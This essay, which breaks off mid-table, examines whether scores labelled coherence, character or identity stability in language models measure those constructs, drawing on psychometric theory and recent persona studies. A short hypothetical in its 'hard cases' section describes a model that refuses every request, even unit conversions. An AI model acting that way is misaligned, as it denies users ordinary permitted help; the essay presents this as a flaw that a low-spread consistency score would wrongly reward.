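# Construct validity of scores for AI model coherence, character and identity stability

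## What a score must do to measure a construct

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a construct. A construct is a property, such as anxiety, intelligence or caution, that people infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for tests of human ability and personality. It now matters for large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers and developers publish scores for these models under names like "coherence", "character" and "stable identity", but a score can be precise without measuring the property it is named after.

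In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 20 statements about caution, such as "I check my facts before I answer", and the model rates its agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researcher averages the 20 ratings into one score and repeats the exercise 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The scores average 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs (roughly, the typical distance of a run's score from the average). The researcher reports this as "stable identity".

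*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) covers repeated questionnaire runs in Chinese and English. It concludes that the models' answers and abstentions "encode reproducible model identity", though how stable the patterns are depends on the language and the construct. "Identity" here means roughly that a statistical procedure can identify which model filled in the questionnaire, much as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing their character. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also examines consistent questionnaire answers, but warns that consistency across generation settings does not imply an enduring personality.

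### From the number to the name

Several claims lie between a standard deviation of 0.1 and the words "stable identity":

- Further runs of the same questionnaire would give about the same score. Thirty runs are decent evidence for this.
- So would a questionnaire with other wording, another order of items or another language. All 30 runs used one version.
- The ratings reflect how cautiously the model acts when it has a real task. Nobody watched it act.
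- Caution is one of the features that make this model, or the persona it enacts, the particular one it is.
- The model keeps those features over time and across contexts. Every run started from the same blank conversation, so no run could show this.

Researchers can test most of these claims directly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire about basic beliefs, keeping the meaning, and gave the new version to each of eight models ten times. This tests the claim about wording, but not the claims about action and identity.

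### Where the spread comes from

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every possible next token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers one caution item with "4" 80% of the time, "5" 15% of the time and "3" 5% of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44. At temperature 0.5, the share of "4" rises to 96% and the standard deviation falls to 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always answers "4" and the standard deviation approaches zero. The trained model is the same in every case, so if low spread measured stable identity, a user could make the model's identity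 more stable just by lowering the temperature.

The standard deviation also depends on the length of the questionnaire. If the 20 answers vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 0.44/√20, or about 0.10, the figure in the invented report. With 80 such items, it would be about 0.05.

Scores also depend on the persona prompt, the text placed before the questions that assigns the model a character to enact. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models enacted personas with different intensities of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) over 50 runs. The choice of persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, while the choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%. Someone who saw only the 50 runs of a single persona would find tightly clustered scores and might attribute that consistency to the model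 rather than the prompt.

People answering rating scales often agree with statements regardless of what they say, or favour one part of the scale. Questionnaire designers try to catch this by reversing some items, so that agreement sometimes counts against the trait. A model that answered "4" to every statement would get a spread of zero.

Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by using an LLM judge, a second language model that rates what the first one wrote. This lets them score many actual conversations. But the judge's outputs are also sampled, and it has its own biases, so its ratings depend on the judge as well as the text. A judge that rates every text as highly consistent will produce very steady scores even if the texts are inconsistent.

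### Reliability and validity

Most evidence about scores comes as correlations. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together across a set of subjects. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity, gives the example of a supposed creativity test, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance (.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variance. This range is wide, but it is much more informative than just calling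 the test "valid".

Reliability is the share of variance in a score that is not measurement error. In the classical model, an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E, and reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. The invented report gives the run-to-run variance, which is 0.1² = 0.01, but not the variance between models. If other models' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance between models is 0.09 and the reliability of a single run is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. If their averages are all close to 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. A questionnaire can therefore have the same low run-to-run spread whether it separates models well or hardly separates them.

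A common estimate of this ratio is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the form

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within)

where MS_between reflects differences between subjects' averages, MS_within reflects differences among repeats of the same subject, and k is the number of repeats. The subjects in that study were personas, and the scores were features of their language. An ICC of 0.5 means that the persona explains half of the variation. The model Qwen3-4B averaged 0.505, while MiniMax-M2-Her averaged 0.166, so most of the variety in its language was noise.

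Reliability can also differ a lot between questions put to the same model. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as a range of personas. The ICC was lowest, at 0.645, for interest in politics and highest, at 0.947, for how far the persona felt personally responsible for limiting climate change. For whether people can be trusted, the ICC was 0.812, even though a persona gave the same answer all three times in only 30.4% of cases, because answers varied more between personas than within them. Differences between models can be smaller relative to each model's own inconsistency. The eight models in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* contradicted their own earlier answers 13% of the time on average and one another's 22% of the time. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, contradicted itself 21% of the time.

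Many questionnaire studies report Cronbach's alpha instead, which concerns agreement among the items within a questionnaire:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is high when subjects who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, and it also rises with k. Researchers normally compute it across different subjects. Across the 30 runs of the invented case, it would be about zero, because the items are independent and the variance of their total therefore equals the sum of their variances. If all 20 answers rose and fell together from run to run, alpha would reach 1, and the standard deviation of the average score would grow from 0.10 to 0.44. So a model's answers to the same questionnaire can look very consistent by one of these measures and very inconsistent by another.

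None of these statistics is evidence of validity by itself. Low reliability does limit validity, since a score with a reliability of 0.645 cannot be expected to correlate above about 0.80 with anything else. But Cronbach and Meehl argue that whether stable retest scores are encouraging depends on the theory of the construct, and that high internal consistency may even lower validity. A mood test with perfectly stable scores is suspect, for example, because mood should change from week to week. Similarly, some run-to-run variation in a model's answers may be what a researcher wants to measure.

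What else it takes is a matter of long dispute, and there are three main accounts.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with traits that have no accepted measure. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the whole system of laws a nomological network. The laws relate constructs to observable things, constructs to each other, and observable things to each other. At least some of the laws must involve observations.

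"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test that someone proposes as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation alone doesn't show that the test measures anxiety, because it might measure something else, such as academic ambition. Further studies then find that scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aim. Together, these results fit anxiety but not ambition.

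The invented report has no such network. Building one would require stating what else should be true of a model with a stable identity. Perhaps its answers should stay the same after a long conversation on another subject, its conduct in real tasks should match its ratings, and the spread should not depend on how often it picks "4". Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than a plain retest, and gave the example of changing the instructions from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". That experiment takes minutes with a model. If the caution score swings widely when the instructions change, it can reflect the model's typical behaviour only to a limited extent.

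Critics reply that real nomological networks are too loose to identify any construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, quotes the psychometrician Denny Borsboom as saying that few if any theoretical terms in psychology can be identified unambiguously by their relations. Cronbach and Meehl had already conceded much of this: psychologists would know exactly what anxiety is only when they knew all the laws involving it, and until then an incomplete network gives the word whatever meaning it has. Freiesleben adds that the looseness comes partly from the difficulty of testing the same people on many constructs, whereas the same LLM can be given any number of tests. That makes the data easier to collect but helps less with the theory, since even a thousand correlations will not identify a construct if nobody said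 beforehand which should be high and which near zero.

### An argument for an interpretation

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a judgment of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores and the actions people base on it, rather than a property of the test itself. The same 30 runs could therefore support the interpretation "this model fills in this form consistently" without supporting "this model has a stable identity".

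Messick named two ways the interpretation of a score can go wrong. A measure may leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as 20 questions about caution leave out most of what people mean by a model's identity. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance), such as sampling temperature. To guard against both, he listed six aspects of evidence: the content of the test, the processes behind the answers, the scoring, generalisation to other tasks and occasions, relations with other measures, and the consequences of use. Evidence of relations with other measures includes the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods.

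Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which one sets out the claims that lead from responses to interpretation and use, then tests the weakest. The bulleted claims about the caution questionnaire are a rough argument of this kind. Kane's own example, a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, rested on seven assumptions. Messick pointed out that none of them covered the way a total score lets strength in one algebra skill cancel weakness in another. The caution score has the same gap. If one answer drops from 5 to 3 between runs while another rises from 3 to 5, the average stays the same, so the score looks stable even though both answers changed.

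The evidence a score needs also depends on how it will be used. Modest evidence is enough for a researcher who wants to tell models apart by their questionnaire answers. But a company that plans to leave an agent running unattended for a month because its identity score is good needs evidence about how agents behave over periods that long.

Most of the criticism concerns this inclusion of use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it in some way. Messick had already answered a version of this complaint by saying that values were always part of the scores, starting with the label. On this view, bad consequences make a score invalid only if they come from a flaw in the measurement. A related objection is that the concept is too big to be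 practical, and Shepard (2016) replies that investigators can use Kane's approach to identify the claims that are most critical to check.

Cizek's separation of interpretation from use seems workable for the questionnaire, where the interpretation is doubtful before anyone uses the score. But Messick's point about labels also applies with some force, because "low run-to-run variance on a caution form" and "stable identity" can describe the same data, and only the second sounds like a reason to trust the model.

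### An attribute that causes the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that earlier accounts had made a simple idea complicated. It proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. The paper concludes that validation research should investigate how the attribute produces the scores rather than how the scores correlate with measures of other attributes.

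The invented report does badly by this standard. If identity stability is a property of the trained model, it stayed fixed when the temperature setting changed, yet the spread still changed. A better study would hold the sampling settings constant, compare versions of one model trained to keep their character more or less firmly, and test whether and how the training changed the spread. It would also have to examine variation within a single model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that when a statistical model describes differences between people, its causal interpretation does not carry over to what happens within one person. By the same reasoning, an explanation of why models differ from each other does not automatically explain why one model's 30 runs differ.

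Freiesleben finds the causal account's demand that the attribute exist hard to defend for LLMs, because it is unclear what possessing a trait would mean beyond showing a pattern of behaviour. Interpretability research, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a model's outputs, could locate the attribute, but Freiesleben answers that it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or addition, and has not robustly mapped anything as broad as reasoning. A stricter defender of the causal account could accept that if the attribute does not exist, nobody can measure it and people should stop claiming to. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

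That answer is stronger for capabilities than for identity. Someone who learns that a model reasons well can guess fairly well which tasks it will get right. In the invented case, it is much less clear what anyone could predict from "stable identity", except that the model will keep filling in the form the same way.

### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's account offers the best foundation for AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models). He argues that the causal account requires too much metaphysics, and that Messick and Kane concentrate on what follows from a score and give little help in working out what the construct is, which is what is most in doubt for LLMs. He does not see the accounts as strict rivals, and expects Kane's questions to become more pressing once researchers have better theories and the legal and ethical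 uses of scores become more prominent.

In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers specify the network before writing any test items, meaning the tasks that make up the capability and its expected relations to other capabilities. They then build a benchmark for each task and check that it samples the task fairly, agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and predicts the outcomes it should. Next they compare the actual correlations with the expected ones. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. Reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. When the data don't match these expectations, either the benchmark or the theory may be at fault, and the correlations cannot show which. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is a young craft.

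The argument concerns capabilities such as reasoning, for which decades of research on people can serve as a first draft of the network. For identity stability, there is no comparably settled theory of what should and should not go along with a stable identity in a system that can run as thousands of separate conversations and take on a new persona at every prompt. Anyone developing an identity score would therefore have to do the step that Freiesleben puts first largely from scratch.

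### How often the evidence is missing

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. He adds that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures. The same applies to 30 matching questionnaires, whose agreement is uninformative if the questionnaire is not a valid measure.

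The best count for language models comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They coded each article's definition of the phenomenon, choice of tasks, scoring method and support for its claims. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the articles, and agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This agreement is only moderate, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

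| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| An LLM judge for at least some of the scoring | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested. The 53.4% figure is also more generous than it looks, because Bean and colleagues counted cases in which authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The 35.2% who compared their benchmark with similar ones came closer to what Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, but such a comparison may not check that the score is distinct from measures of something else. Outside researchers have begun to run both checks. *What AI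 Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent validity (agreement between measures of one construct) and discriminant validity (distinctness from measures of others) to 56 existing benchmarks.

The review stops at 2024, leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and deals mainly with capabilities, so it gives no direct rate for scores of character or identity. In one relevant example, Bean and colleagues credit a benchmark built on established psychometric categories with clear and widely agreed definitions, in contrast to benchmarks of "harmlessness". But those definitions describe traits in people, and agreement about them does not establish whether a model's ratings on the same items measure anything similar.

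## Coherence, character and identity stability are different properties

The claims that a model is coherent, that it has a firm character and that its identity is stable need different evidence, because they are about different sorts of thing. Someone who sees 30 nearly identical questionnaire scores might conclude any of the three.

Coherence is the degree to which a model's answers, choices or actions could all belong to one agent. It is a property of a set of outputs, which can come from one conversation or many. To judge it, a researcher needs the set and a rule for which outputs conflict, for example that one adviser can't both recommend a drug and warn against it for the same patient.

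Character is a model's lasting dispositions to act, value and speak in particular ways across situations. A disposition includes what the model would do in situations that haven't come up yet, so researchers have to infer it from the ones that have. They can write it as P(b | s), the probability of each behaviour b in each situation s. For a cautious model, the probability of double-checking should be high when a mistake would be serious, and can be low when the task is to write a limerick.

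Identity stability is the degree to which a specified model, persona or agent keeps its defining features over time, across contexts or through a change of underlying model. A claim about identity stability is incomplete unless it specifies the thing, the features and the changes through which those features should persist. If the features are dispositions, the test is whether P(b | s) is about the same in June as in March.

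### Which thing keeps its identity

With a language model, at least four things could count as the one that persists over time. The first is the weights, the numbers set during training, which don't change until someone trains the model again. The second is a single conversation, from its first message to its last. The third is a persona, a character the model enacts, which can appear in many conversations. The fourth is an agent with stored memory, which has files or a database outside the model, and software copies selected items from them into each new conversation.

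In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. On that view, the 30 questionnaire runs involved 30 different interlocutors.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion, because different data centres may process successive messages and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character arises in the exchange between user and model, not inside the model, where Birch looks for it. They argue, as a plausible rather than proven view, that the character is real if crediting it with beliefs and desires is an efficient and accurate way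 to predict the conversation. If they are right, a character could survive a change of model halfway through a conversation, and a study of one set of weights would not detect this. Someone who sides with Birch can still measure how similar the outputs stay, but shouldn't call the result a measure of a lasting self.

*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent with stored memory. Ada runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which by itself carries nothing over between sessions. Software supplies the model with an identity document containing a fixed statement and eleven values, along with relevant memories and samples of Ada's earlier replies. None of this changes the model's weights, so Ada could in principle move to another model.

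An accident with a similar agent shows that the candidates can separate. In February 2026 "Paul", an always-on assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, responded to an ordinary greeting by treating Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the software around the model, which put the persona into the system prompt (the privileged instructions that precede a conversation) when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The resumed session had the same weights and an intact conversation history, but no persona.

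Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. When the software supplied the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it supplied the persona only at the start and then sent automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as ignoring the user or speaking of Paul in the third person. After a conversation with a human that contained many references to the persona, none of 20 sessions lost Paul in this way, even without the persona prompt. So the conversation history can sometimes maintain a persona for a while.

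The failures were also easy to miss. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally who was speaking. Only one still answered as Paul, and the other 17 answered as Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the persona prompt answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro devised this way of sorting the answers after coders had disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). The question covers only what an agent calls itself, so an agent that answers as Claude might still have Paul's manners and priorities.

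Text that defines an agent's identity may be in storage but missing from the model's input when the agent acts. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) divides an agent's identity into components, such as a name, a role and a privacy rule, and examines at which steps each could influence the model's next output. It proposes a weak score, the share of time windows in which every component is present at some step, and a strong score, the share in which all of them are present at the same step. If three components each appear in all ten windows but appear together at the same step in only four, the weak score is 1.0 and the strong score is 0.4. This agent could correctly answer separate questions about its name, role and rules, and still break the privacy rule because the rule wasn't in its input when it acted. Even a high strong score doesn't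 establish character, because a model can ignore a rule that is in its input.

### How consistent people are

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how consistent someone has to be to have a character. If traits determined behaviour directly, the most talkative people at a party should also be the most talkative in a seminar. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that tested such predictions. The correlations between behaviour in different situations were no higher than about .3 to .4, according to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of variance that behaviour in two situations shares, which is at most about 9% to 16%.

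One response was to average over many occasions. If single occasions correlate at r, two averages of n occasions each should correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single observations correlate at r = .3, averages of 21 observations (three a day for a week) correlate at .90. Fleeson found that when participants rated their own current behaviour several times a day, their averages for one week typically correlated at about .9 with their averages for another. But the typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than the averages varied from person to person. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for such momentary states, so at least two thirds of the variance is within people.

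Fleeson concludes that both sides of the debate were right, because traits predict a person's average behaviour very well but their behaviour at a given moment poorly. A trait is therefore best understood as a wide distribution of momentary states whose mean hardly changes.

Averages also discard information. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) argues that people have characteristic if-then patterns, such as getting aggressive if an adult scolds them but not if another child teases them. Its main evidence comes from a summer camp where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when a peer teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child with the norm for each situation, which removed children's general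 tendency to behave worse when teased. They then correlated each child's profile across the situations in one sample of occasions with that child's profile in another.

These correlations averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. They would have averaged zero if the remaining variation had been noise, so this is good evidence that if-then patterns exist, though the pattern for prosocial talk was weak. One child was especially aggressive when an adult gave a warning and another when a peer approached in a friendly way, a difference that averaging over situations would have hidden.

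Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, used the same research to argue against a view of good character that goes back to Aristotle. On that view, virtues are robust (they show up reliably in very different situations), and people who have one good trait tend to have others. Doris begins with a 1972 experiment in which a stranger dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 people who had found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. Doris accepts that people may behave reliably when much the same situation recurs, and calls these dispositions local traits, but he doubts that they add up to something as broad as compassion.

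The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reviews several replies from defenders of virtue. Some say that variation across situations can be a rational response to different demands. This may excuse someone who walks past a stranger in distress because they're late for a talk they promised to give, but finding a dime is not a reason to help anyone. Others say that virtue is rare, or a skill that takes long practice, so experiments on ordinary people can't refute it. They must then explain how the few virtuous people become virtuous.

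The evidence is also in dispute. *A plague on both your houses* argues that the studies critics of virtue rely on most have replicated poorly, and that most defenders of virtue ignored this weakness and instead made claims that no evidence could refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that a wide range of findings supports the view that behaviour is sensitive to situations. It adds that Doris and other sceptics are often misread as denying that people have different dispositions.

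I think local traits are the useful part of Doris's account for language models, and they would remain useful even if the dime experiment failed to replicate.

A model that fills in the same caution form the same way 30 times has shown at most a local trait. People apply this standard to each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* points out that we wouldn't call someone honest if they told the truth to friends but consistently lied to parents and teachers.

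### Five hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on cases that a single score for "consistency" would lump together.

| Case | Coherence | Character | Identity stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives the same empty refusal to every request | Present, but trivial | Absent, apart from a habit of refusing | Present only if refusing is the defining feature |
| A model is warm to a grieving user and blunt to a programmer | Present | Present if the pattern recurs | Unknown from two conversations |
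| A persona never slips, but the operator assigns it anew each day | Present | Present in the persona, not shown for the weights | Present for the persona, absent for any agent that is supposed to remember yesterday |
| An agent revises its values for good reasons | Present before and after the change | Partly changed | Absent if the old values were defining features |
| An agent has steady dispositions but contradictory beliefs | Absent | Present | Present if the dispositions are the defining features |

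A model that refuses every request never contradicts itself, because it never commits itself to anything. A cautious agent treats dangerous requests differently from harmless ones, but this model would refuse even to convert inches to centimetres. It would still get a perfect score on any measure based on low spread in its responses.

The warm and blunt model shows the opposite problem. Suppose judges rate warmth from 1 to 7, and this model scores 6 with grieving users and 2 with programmers, week after week. A uniform model scores 4 with everyone. Both average 4 and are perfectly repeatable, but a score that penalises variation across users would favour the uniform model. Mischel and Shoda's method gives a fairer comparison. If models in general average 5 with grieving users and 3 with programmers, and both standard deviations are 1, the variable model is one standard deviation above average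 with grieving users and one below with programmers. The uniform model is one below and one above, so the two profiles are equally distinctive. A model that scored 5 and 3 would also vary, but only in the way that models generally do.

When an operator assigns a model the same persona each day, much of the persona's stability comes from the prompt. If the operator assigns a pirate persona tomorrow instead, the same weights may enact it just as steadily. Without stored memory, only the text of the prompt carries over from today's conversation to tomorrow's.

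An agent that revises its values is the hardest case. For example, an agent that manages a clinic's appointments might cancel the slots of patients who arrive late, then start holding their slots after it learns that most of them depend on one unreliable bus route. Keeling and Street summarise the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of psychological continuity as overlapping chains of connections, such as memories, lasting beliefs and intentions that someone later carries out. If the agent remembers why it changed its policy, it is plausibly continuous with its earlier self in this sense, even though some of its features have changed. Whether its identity was stable depends on whether strictness about lateness was a defining feature, which researchers should decide before the change. They also shouldn't pool its decisions from before and after, because that would make a sensible change of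 mind look like incoherence.

An agent can have a very steady character and still hold contradictory beliefs. It can be patient, polite and careful for months, yet tell users that a supplement is safe when they ask about its benefits and unsafe when they ask about its risks. Repeating each question won't expose the contradiction if the answer is always the same, so a researcher has to compare the answers to different questions.

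### Whether language models have personalities

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, take six characteristics that psychologists use to define personality traits and ask whether models' answers to personality tests satisfy them. They concentrate on tests of the Big Five, a widely used list of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They conclude that models fully meet none of the six:

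- Traits are internal. Some studies find that a model's answers hang together across items and tests, but others find large differences between test formats. The answers may just reproduce patterns in the training text.
- Traits are stable over time. Repeated tests have given similar scores in some studies and limited stability in another, and there is too little data on retest reliability to settle the matter.
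- Traits are consistent across situations. Models' scores shift with the wording of the prompt, the persona it assigns and the conversation partner.
- Traits distinguish individuals. Most models produce much the same flattering profile, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism.
- Traits influence behaviour. Personalities that researchers assign by prompt affect writing and risk-taking, but self-reported traits don't consistently predict things like honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
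- Traits are good summaries of an individual. Items such as "I am the life of the party" hardly apply to a model, models often refuse to answer them, and the answers have a different statistical structure from people's.

This is a strong case against reading Big Five scores as though they came from a person, but a weaker one against character in language models, partly because the studies behind it concern different bearers of character. If a model takes on whatever personality a prompt assigns, that counts against a fixed trait in the weights, but it's what one would expect if the character belongs to the persona. People would also fail a strict test of consistency across situations, as Mischel's correlations show. The similarity between models is harder to explain away, because a profile that nearly all models share can't reveal much about any particular one.

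Zierahn and colleagues suggest that models may still have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions or how readily they adapt, and that researchers should test these against the same six criteria.

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) are more willing to use the word "personality" in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They prompted agents to be high or low in one Big Five trait, then put the agents in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. An LLM judge found clear differences between the high and low versions in the small talk and the joint decision, but weaker or only partial differences in the other two. Han and colleagues suggest that this variation may be human-like adaptation rather than inconsistency. They draw on Whole Trait Theory,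 which combines Fleeson's distributions with an account of the goals, beliefs and emotions that produce the variation.

Some of the apparent flexibility may come from the judge, because it had access to the setting of each conversation and a simple word count on the same data showed much less adaptation. Words for positive emotions made up about 10.3% of the text from highly agreeable agents and 4.6% of the text from disagreeable ones, and these figures hardly changed between settings. It's also possible that an angry dispute overrides the personality prompt. To tell adaptation from interference, researchers could use the test from the summer camp study and check whether each agent's pattern across settings recurs in a second set of conversations.

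"Personality" seems a defensible word for a recurring distribution of behaviour, as long as researchers say whether it belongs to a model or to a persona.

### A stable persona can be a poor likeness

When a persona is supposed to represent real people, its accuracy matters as well as its stability. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a study of simulated students with ADHD. Such simulations might one day help to train teachers. Five models enacted personas with low, moderate or high symptom intensity, and three LLM raters scored the personas' symptoms from 0 to 36.

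Over nine turns of free conversation, the ratings of high-intensity personas fell by 4.0 points. When the researchers used fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1. The personas were more stable by this measure, but not necessarily more like real students. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that fixed questions can keep drawing out the symptoms that researchers want to observe, and can make the conversation less natural.

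Five psychologists also rated 20 of the personas' written accounts of a working day, and their scores agreed very closely with the LLM raters' scores (an intraclass correlation of .95). This supports the LLM raters' use of the form, but it doesn't show that the personas resemble people with ADHD, because nobody compared the two.

An accurate persona may even need to be less stable. In separate conversations, the self-reported scores of moderate-intensity personas had a standard deviation of 5.04, against 1.79 for high-intensity ones. These figures pool five models and three prompt formats, so some of the spread comes from differences between models. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suspect that moderate personas vary more because training data contain few descriptions of moderate symptoms, but they also note that mild ADHD in people varies a lot with context. If the personas' scores vary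 for that second reason, steadier scores would make them less accurate. The paper also cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students noticed a similar fault. The simulated students' language was uniformly complex, unlike real learners' language.

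## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix works

The psychologists and the LLM raters scored the ADHD personas using the same form. They would have agreed just as closely if the form mostly measured how disorganised a text sounds, whatever the cause. To find out what a score measures, researchers need to measure the same trait with a second method, and also measure a second trait for comparison.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a research design. A researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods, puts all the correlations in one table and checks whether they are high between measures of the same trait and low between measures of different traits.

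### Why two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. Scores on a caution questionnaire depend on how cautious a model is, but also on anything else that makes it choose high numbers on a rating scale. The unwanted variation that the method adds to the scores is called method variance.

A researcher who measures one trait with one method can't separate the trait's effect on the scores from the method's. Suppose the researcher has measured models' caution with a questionnaire and adds a second method, in which people rate how cautious each model is in conversation. If the two caution scores correlate, a tendency to choose high numbers on the questionnaire can't fully explain it, because the models didn't choose the ratings. But both scores might reflect something broader, such as a polite tone. Adding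 warmth as a second trait helps to check this. If questionnaire caution correlates as highly with rated warmth as with rated caution, the two caution scores probably share something other than caution.

Measuring two traits with only one method can't show why their scores correlate. Campbell and Fiske mention ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated .63. The ratings alone can't show whether intelligent teachers have better voices or the raters let an overall impression influence both ratings, a bias psychologists call the halo effect.

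The methods should also be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, to validity, which is agreement between very different ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds a matrix from two self-report questionnaires, so agreement between them is fairly close to the reliability end. The study compares self-reports with ratings of behaviour in a separate analysis.

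### A worked example

In an invented study, 40 models fill in a questionnaire about caution and warmth, and people rate both traits in a sample of each model's conversations. That gives four scores per model. The table shows the correlations between these scores across models, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Questionnaire caution | Questionnaire warmth | Rated caution | Rated warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
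| Questionnaire caution | (.90) | | | |
| Questionnaire warmth | .60 | (.90) | | |
| Rated caution | .55 | .15 | (.60) | |
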